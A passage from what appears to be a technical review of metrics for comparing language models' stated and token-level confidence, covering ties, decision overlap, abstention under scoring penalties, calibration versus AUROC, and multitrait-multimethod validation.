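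Ties also limit which rejection rates a user can choose. When Qwen3-32B stated its confidence in its sentiment labels for film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. To get finer scores, Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each stated digit with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 87 instead of 90. With these scores, reaching an accuracy of at least 98% required rejecting only 28.1% of the answers.

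The old and new scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 on these reviews. More than half of the stated numbers were 95, and those ties alone limit the correlation to about 0.935, so the two scores hardly ever ranked a pair in opposite orders. The improvement came almost entirely from breaking ties, and a rank correlation this close to its maximum can't show that improvement.

### Overlap at equal coverage

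The overlap $O$ directly measures how far two formats would lead a model to answer the same questions, which none of these curves shows. To compute it, we set the thresholds so that each format covers the same share $c$ of the questions, then find the share of questions answered under one format that are also answered under the other. This doesn't require correctness labels.

Two unrelated formats would have an overlap of $c$ on average, so 80% coverage produces an 80% overlap by chance. The corrected score is

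$$\frac{O - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for overlap at chance level. At equal coverage, it equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. At 80% coverage, chance alone gives an overlap of 80%, so an overlap of 85% has a corrected score of only $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$.

The table applies the measure to the two constructions from earlier in this section. In the first, both AUROCs are 1, accuracy is 0.9 and the correlation is -0.46. In the second, the AUROCs are 1 and 0 and the correlation is 0.715.

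| Coverage | Overlap, reversed groups | Corrected | Overlap, moved errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | -0.60 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 100% | 1.00 | 94% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 95% | -0.05 | 95% | -0.05 |

The reversed formats agree perfectly at 90% coverage, where both select exactly the right answers, but a user who wanted answers to only half of the questions would get mostly different answers from each format. An average over all coverages would hide how much agreement depends on coverage, so the researcher should report agreement at the coverage the software will use and at a few values around it.

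Ties can make equal coverage impossible. The simplest solution is to compare the formats only at coverages that both can reach. Otherwise, the researcher can break ties at random many times and report the average overlap.

### Answering and passing for points

A model that can choose to answer or pass sets its own coverage. When the prompt states the payoffs, a researcher can compare each decision with the model's stated confidence. Under the scoring rule described earlier, if a mistake loses $\lambda$ points, the confidence threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Ghosh and colleagues used a loss of 2 points, which gives a threshold of 2/3.

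Their small models still abstained on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Abstaining at a stated confidence of 90 would make sense only if a wrong answer lost at least 9 points, since $9/10 = 0.9$.

The passes were inconsistent with the stated numbers, but they may have been good decisions and more sensible than the numbers. The models were right on only 28% of the 842 matched questions, and at that accuracy answering loses $2 - 3 \times 0.28 = 1.16$ points on average.

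The larger models in the study by Wang and colleagues made the opposite error: they almost never abstained at any penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the stated confidence. It gives every inconsistent decision the same weight, however far the confidence is from the threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure this distance, which they count as zero when the decision is consistent. The table gives averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns show points per question, scaled for the size of the penalty.

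| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Mean distance | Points, own decisions | Points, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | -0.853 | -0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | -0.688 | -0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | -0.610 | -0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | -0.790 | -0.369 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano had similarly low consistency, but GPT-5-nano's mean distance was six times as large. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.909, so a model that answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 is inconsistent by less than 0.01, which could easily come from rounding.

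The last column shows the result when software applied the threshold to the stated confidence instead of letting the model decide. This improved every model's score, but the improvement is weak evidence that the confidences were informative, because a model that always abstained would score 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored under the threshold rule.

### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

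Without stated payoffs, there is no correct threshold, but a researcher can still ask whether higher confidence goes with answering. Kumaran's study of June 2026 did this with fixed answers, which the models rated before they knew that they could later abstain. For each format, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the decision:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

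The table covers four models that answered without reasoning, on two datasets each. The median for the stated number leaves out Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the replies were 100.

| Format | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Stated number | 0.51 to 0.68 | -0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | -0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

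Stated confidence usually predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, while token confidence predicted both about equally well. For labels, the AUROC was higher for the decision than for correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four datasets, with a median difference of 0.16. The differences for stated confidence remained when Kumaran removed the warning to be cautious from the abstention prompt.

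A positive gap can occur even if stated confidence is a perfectly honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model abstains whenever it is below 0.5. Confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some answers at 0.3 are right and some at 0.9 are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is lower. At confidence $x$, right answers have a density of $2x$ and wrong ones $2(1-x)$, which gives

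$$\int_0^1 2x\,(2x - x^2)\,dx = \frac{5}{6} = 0.83$$

The gap is 0.17, about as large as in the real models.

Kumaran tests for this problem by using a linear regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token confidence predicts. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor the decision to answer or abstain. Instead, it predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When the regression instead removed the part of token confidence that stated confidence predicts, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

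This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something related to the decision but not to correctness, though it is less clear what. The model saw its previous answer when asked for its confidence and for a decision, whereas Kumaran measured token confidence as the model produced the answer. Seeing the answer again could therefore have affected stated confidence and the decision but not token confidence. The regression is also linear, so it can fail to remove some shared information if the true relation is curved.

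A reaction to the abstention request itself is an unlikely explanation. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the model's internal state just after the answer, before the model had seen that request, predicted the decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The contrast with token confidence is less certain for reasoning models, because they have often settled on an answer by the end of a long chain of reasoning, and their token probabilities then carry little information.

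A high AUROC between stated confidence and abstention means that the model's stated confidence is consistent with its decisions to answer or abstain, but both may still be poor guides to which answers are right.

### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confidence matches other kinds of action in three settings, using seven models that ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

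In the first test, models gave probabilities for future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on the same events at stated market odds. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.55 should bet on it if the market odds imply 0.45. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

In the second setting, models could answer a trivia question or, if unsure, call a search tool. In the third, a user told them their answer was wrong, and they could keep it or change it. These settings have no correct threshold, so Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten bins by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and the share of questions answered without a search, or of answers kept. The correlations were mostly positive but varied greatly. When users objected, the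 correlation averaged 0.84 over four datasets for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The correlation also depended on the confidence format. For Llama on SimpleQA, it was 0.64 with sampling agreement and -0.89 with the probability that the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. As with other binned correlations, even a value of 0.84 could come from a model that keeps its answers only slightly more often when it is confident.

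Pal and colleagues also conclude that good calibration doesn't predict consistent action. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across models. But with seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero, so a fairly strong relation remains possible. Their ranking of formats is also uncertain, because they tested the formats in different settings. Sampling agreement had the highest average consistency (0.61, against 0.36 for stated confidence), but they used it only in the third setting and stated confidence only in the first two.

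### Explanations other than incoherence

A model whose decisions don't match its stated confidence may have misunderstood the payoffs. Pal and colleagues checked for this with bets on a fair coin at unfair odds. Six of the seven models always bet on the favourable side, so a general inability to understand bets can't explain their results on real events. The seventh, Gemma 2 9B, failed in two of four cases. Ghosh and colleagues tested even smaller models, and confusion about the scoring could explain many of those models' decisions to abstain.

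The worked examples in the prompt could also matter. The coin-toss prompt included an example of a bet on each side, but the Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print has one only for a bet on "Yes". Models that copied this example would bet against their own forecasts whenever the forecasts favoured "No". Learning the market price is a weaker explanation, because a forecaster who had said 0.70 might lower this to 0.55 on seeing a price of 0.45, which would justify a smaller bet but not one on the other side.

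A model may also interpret the payoffs correctly but add penalties of its own. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a rescaled token confidence of about 77% when it was told to be cautious but given no payoffs. This would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were $0.77/0.23 = 3.3$ times the reward for a right one. The prompt also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. If a model was 80% confident in its choice assuming a correct option existed, but put the chance of there being none at 20%, its overall confidence would be only 64%.

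Extra penalties could explain a threshold that is too high or too low, but not one that stays the same when the stated penalty changes. The models in the study by Wang and colleagues barely reacted to a thousandfold increase in the stated penalty, so they must have largely ignored it. GPT-4o did respond when Kumaran and colleagues gave it an explicit threshold, but with a strong bias toward abstaining. When told to abstain if its confidence was below about 46%, it abstained half the time at a confidence of 80%.

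The decision to abstain may also refer to a different answer from the one whose confidence was measured. In that study, abstaining was a fifth option beside the four answers, and when it appeared, the model's original choice remained its most probable answer on only 82% of the questions. Whether the format works can also depend on the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o led Gemma 3 27B to abstain on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the study used a better one, chosen from 20 paraphrases.

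To help separate these explanations, the researcher can add questions with known probabilities under the same payoffs. With a loss of 2 points for a mistake, a model should accept a bet that a die will show five or less (probability 0.83) and pass on a bet that it will show three or less (probability 0.50). If the model gets these wrong, the researcher can infer little about its confidence from its passes on ordinary questions. If it gets them right, the researcher can hold each answer fixed, vary the penalty, and check whether the model passes more often as the penalty rises, starting with the answers it rated lowest.

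## When metrics give opposite verdicts

Two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of formats when the formats differ in a way that affects only one metric. The table covers three such differences. "Reordering right answers" means swapping one format's confidences among the right answers only.

| Metric | Change of scale, same order | Reordering right answers | Crowding on few values | Correctness labels |
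|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | no effect | changes it | lowers its maximum; undefined for a constant | not needed |
| Difference in value | changes it | usually changes it | can make it small by chance | not needed |
| Calibration curves | changes them | no effect | leaves few points, which may all be on the diagonal | needed |
| AUROC | no effect | no effect | pulls it toward 0.5 through ties | needed |
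| Decision overlap | no effect at equal coverage; changes it at a fixed threshold | changes it if answers cross the threshold | limits the coverages a user can choose | not needed |

ECE and AUROC often conflict. Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of obtaining a model's confidence. The table shows results for four of them on PopQA, averaged over 11 models. The attention score comes from the parts of the model that pass information between tokens.

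| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Sequence likelihood, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Boosted token probability | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The method with the best ECE has the worst AUROC, and vice versa. This conflict matters less than it seems, because a user with some graded answers can lower the ECE of a poorly scaled score by rescaling it. In the two middle rows, rescaling the sequence likelihood on graded questions lowered its ECE from 0.39 to 0.28 and left its AUROC at 0.84. But no rescaling that keeps the order can improve the attention score's AUROC of 0.61. The two metrics sometimes agree. A probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question did well on both, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, while stated confidence did badly on both, with an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66.

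### Three measurements for 30 models

The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, including grammar judgments, paraphrases and MMLU, each model chose an option and stated a confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all options. The study then measured three things separately:

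- association, the correlation between stated and token confidence
- distance, the gap between them after dividing the stated number by 10
- calibration, the ECE of stated confidence against correctness

| Measurement | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

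Instruction-tuned models look slightly better by correlation but worse by distance and ECE. Only the difference in ECE is clear. The p-values for correlation and distance are almost the same, although they fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for those two differences is about equally strong.

The instruction-tuned models differed from the base models much more in ECE than in distance because both formats gave higher confidence in the instruction-tuned models. Their token confidence averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 in the base models, although they were no more accurate. When two formats rise together, the distance between them barely changes, but both move away from accuracy.

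The three measurements sometimes agree. Among base models, average correlation rose from 0.081 for Llama to 0.137 for Mistral and 0.180 for Qwen, while distance and ECE both fell in the same order.

On CoQA and TriviaQA, two tasks with free-text answers, the study compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. Entropy is not on a probability scale, so only the correlation was usable. On each task, the instruction-tuned version had the higher correlation in nine of ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. Correlations for the instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, but only from -0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA. The prompts contained random confidence scores as examples, which may have weakened all these correlations.

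### Why more spread can raise both correlation and distance

Zhang and colleagues also looked for properties that predict agreement across 363 combinations of task, model and prompt. A wider spread of stated confidence was associated with better agreement by correlation but worse agreement by distance. After controlling for 27 other variables, each extra point of standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 10 was associated with a correlation 0.04 higher and a distance 0.08 higher.

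Both effects follow from how the metrics work. A model that states 9 for nearly everything can't show which answers it is less sure of, so some variation is necessary for a correlation. But variation that only weakly follows token confidence also moves many stated values further from it. The mean squared difference between two formats is

$$\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2r\sigma_a\sigma_b + (\mu_a - \mu_b)^2$$

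Suppose token confidence has a standard deviation of 0.20 and its mean differs from that of stated confidence by 0.10. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1 with token confidence, the root mean squared difference between the two is 0.22. If stated confidence instead has a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.2, the root mean squared difference rises to 0.27. The second set of stated scores therefore agrees better with token confidence by correlation but worse by root mean squared difference.

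By the same formula, a varying format is closer to token confidence than a constant with the same mean only if $r > \sigma_b/(2\sigma_a)$. With equal spreads, $r$ must exceed 0.5. The average correlation in the study was 0.135, so by this measure most models would have come closer to their own token confidence by stating one well-chosen number every time.

These regressions are correlational, and the link between the spread of stated confidence and distance is partly arithmetic, because the spread appears in the formula for distance. The study's intervals may also be too narrow, because many of the 363 combinations share a model or a task. One of the study's own comparisons does not fit the regression for distance. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of stated confidence in the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 1.23 to 0.71. The correlation for the family fell from 0.340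 to 0.218, as expected from the regression, but the distance rose from 0.175 to 0.205.

A third regression used an outcome called ECE, but with token confidence in place of accuracy. The higher "ECE" at wider spreads therefore reflects a larger gap between the two formats and doesn't show that spread worsens calibration.

Comparing prompts on the same models is closer to an experiment. In three base models, adding praise such as "You are a genius" before the question raised the average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with token confidence from 0.27 to 0.13. Telling the models to report their token probabilities did not significantly change either figure.

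### The constant answer

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and every format gives 0.70 for every answer.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean difference and mean absolute difference | 0 |
| ECE | 0 |
| Same decision at any fixed threshold | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.5 |
| Resolution | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, Lin's coefficient | undefined |

The first three results are perfect, but the confidences are useless for choosing which answers to check. Closeness and calibration require each value to be near a target, but they don't require the values to differ between answers.

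Statistics software usually returns a missing value for an undefined correlation, and an average over tasks may skip it. If a model's confidence is constant on six tasks and the correlation is 0.5 on each of the other four, the reported average would then be 0.5. The shortcut formula for Spearman's coefficient is more misleading. It gives 1, or perfect agreement, when both formats are constant, because all rank differences are zero.

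Small random variation in the scores is enough to compute a correlation, but it doesn't make the scores useful. The two formats that each gave 0.90 or 0.95 at random are an example.

The simplest protection is to report the number of distinct confidence values and the share of the most common one, which requires no correctness labels. Before their study, Ghosh and colleagues set a rule that a format needed at least three distinct values for a given model and task. The base model's confidence labels failed this rule on all six sets of questions, so the researchers did not compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version. When correctness labels are available, AUROC and resolution show the problem directly.

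Xia and colleagues' "sensitivity" is another check that doesn't need labels. It measures how much more a confidence changes between sampled answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. In their simulation, a constant estimator had an ECE and a sensitivity of zero, but an estimator that returned 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, so a positive value can be noise. A useful score can also have a sensitivity of zero. The hidden-state probe with an AUROC of 0.82 had a sensitivity of 0.00 because its only input is the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same score.

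Training a model to be calibrated can push it toward stating the same confidence for every answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved its replies among a few common values. They attribute this to the training method, which can reinforce only values that the model produces, and a model that almost always states 0.95 rarely produces 0.40. Between two mathematics tests, the trained model's accuracy differed by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%.

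AUROC can also improve while ECE remains high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* includes a later, exploratory run in which Gemma 3 4B learned to state its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.554 to 0.774. But ECE was still about 0.18, because answers given at 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time and those given at 5% were right 22.3% of the time.

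### What low agreement may mean

When two formats agree poorly, the model may have one underlying confidence that at least one format measures badly, or the formats may measure different things. A finer scale or repeated requests should help only in the first case.

Zhang and colleagues take the first view and describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". The model's internal confidence varies from question to question, but the model states the same number for many different internal levels. The stated numbers can still preserve some of their order if the model uses enough of the scale. A channel can also shift all values upward, which would explain why a usable ranking can come with poor calibration.

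Kumaran formulates both views as models that researchers can test. In one, stated confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer. In the other, it is the sum of that evidence and a separate readiness to commit to the answer. The two views lead to different predictions:

| Check | One confidence, reported badly | Different things |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation after allowing for ties and noise | close to 1 | well below 1 |
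| Finer scale, average of repeated requests | correlation rises toward 1 | correlation stays well below 1 |
| Stated confidence after removing what token confidence predicts | predicts nothing | still predicts something, such as abstention |

Ties and noise seem too small to explain the average correlation of 0.135. Ties alone would hold a rank correlation that low only if about 99.4% of a model's replies were the same number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of the same questions and answers in two runs correlated at 0.63, which would limit the correlation with a noise-free score to $\sqrt{0.63} = 0.79$. Both estimates are rough, because the 0.135 is a Pearson correlation and the 0.63 comes from a different study.

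The third check supports the second view. As described earlier, what remained of stated confidence in Kumaran's models predicted abstention but not correctness. When he used all the scores to predict correctness, token confidence by itself accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation, and the stated scores typically added 2%. For abstention, the stronger of the two stated scores alone accounted for 16% to 64%. This difference is less clear in reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence in four of seven comparisons.

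Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' hidden states encode information about accuracy and stated confidence along nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04). The paper attributes poor stated confidence to a failure to read out the accuracy signal that is already there. But perpendicular directions would also be expected if the two kinds of information represented different quantities. Perpendicular directions also don't imply a low correlation, since a model's positions along them can rise and fall together across questions.

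### The multitrait-multimethod test

A correlation between two confidence formats has no natural standard of comparison. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, supplied one for psychological tests by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each. For a language model, the traits could be confidence in the answer and how interesting the question is, and the methods could be rating each with a number and with a word. The correlations in the table are invented, and the diagonal gives each score's reliability.

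| | Confidence, number | Interest, number | Confidence, word | Interest, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, number | 0.85 | | | |
| Interest, number | 0.55 | 0.80 | | |
| Confidence, word | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 | |
| Interest, word | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Campbell and Fiske compare the correlations in four steps:

1. The same trait should correlate clearly above zero across methods. Here the values are 0.30 and 0.35.
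2. These values should exceed those for different traits measured by different methods, 0.15 and 0.12. They do.
3. They should also exceed those for different traits measured by the same method, 0.55 and 0.50. They don't.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, which takes at least three traits to check.

The two confidence formats in this example share something specific to confidence, but the format affects the model's answers more than the trait being measured does. The model may tend to give high numbers on some questions whatever the number is supposed to measure. Noise explains little of the low correlation of 0.30, since correcting for it raises the correlation only to $0.30/\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.75} = 0.38$.

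If the formats reported the same confidence with independent noise, step 3 would succeed for truly unrelated traits, and the corrected correlation would be near 1. If the formats measured different things, the correlation in step 1 could be no higher than those in step 2. The test can therefore reveal habits tied to the format, a third possibility that a single correlation between two confidence scores would miss.

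Such habits were common in the human data that Campbell and Fiske collected. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither method works, only one does, or the supposed trait is not a single thing. They also warn that a restricted range lowers correlations, and that different degrees of restriction are an even greater hazard. The degrees would differ if a model's numerical confidence clustered near 95 while its verbal confidence spread over five labels.

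Marsh et al. extend the method with latent correlations, which estimate how traits are related after separating out measurement error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the matrix to personality scores of language models. That paper compares averages for 25 models, whereas a test of confidence formats would need correlations across questions within one model.

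### Choosing metrics by purpose

Since no metric covers every kind of disagreement, the choice should start from what the confidence is for.

| Purpose | Main measurement | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold from one format to another | share of questions on the same side of the threshold | accuracy above the threshold on graded answers |
| Ranking answers for review | overlap of the lowest-rated answers | AUROC within each task, ties near the cutoff |
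| Abstaining | share of wrong answers at the intended coverage, or points earned | overlap at that coverage |
| Monitoring without labels | changes in overlap, mean difference and crowding | a graded sample from time to time |

A threshold can fail to transfer even between formats that correlate strongly. In the example used for Lin's coefficient, the formats correlated at 0.9 but had means of 0.92 and 0.60. If both are roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.85 accepts about 92% of answers by stated confidence and 11% by token confidence. Lowering the token threshold to 0.32 would raise the second share to about 92% as well. Matching the shares requires no labels, but checking whether the accepted answers are equally accurate requires graded answers.

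When reviewers check only the least confident answers, ties in confidence matter only at the cutoff. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of its replies. A reviewer could still find the least confident tenth, because those answers are all below 100, but checking half of the answers would mean choosing some at random from those tied at 100. Measuring the overlap between the answers that two formats select for review is safer than relying on a correlation over all questions, which rare errors hardly affect.

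Only relative confidence matters in some uses, such as weighting votes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano answer each classification question 16 times and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal weights, 75.3% with three confidence levels and 78.3% with scores from 0 to 10. The three prompts differed, so some of the gain may come from changes in the answers rather than from the weighting.

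Whether calibration matters for abstention depends on how the threshold is set. If software calculates the threshold from the penalty for an error, the confidences must match accuracy. If a team instead picks the threshold by trying several on graded answers, the confidences only need to rank the answers well and take enough distinct values.

Without labels, a monitor can detect that two formats have started to disagree, but it can't identify which one has become worse. It also can't detect a loss of accuracy that leaves both formats unchanged. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while both formats still average 0.8, their difference, correlation and overlap can all stay the same. Regularly grading a small random sample would reveal the fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging answers with high stated confidence but low token confidence. This can direct extra grading to likely errors, but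 the flagged answers need a separate count because they are not a random sample.

The choice of metric also depends on how stable the prompt and answers are. Xia and colleagues recommend robustness to rewording for systems that answer users directly, so that small changes to a prompt don't change which questions the system declines. For systems that pass doubtful answers to a stronger model, they put more weight on sensitivity. When the prompt is fixed and answers vary little, they consider the usual calibration metrics sufficient.
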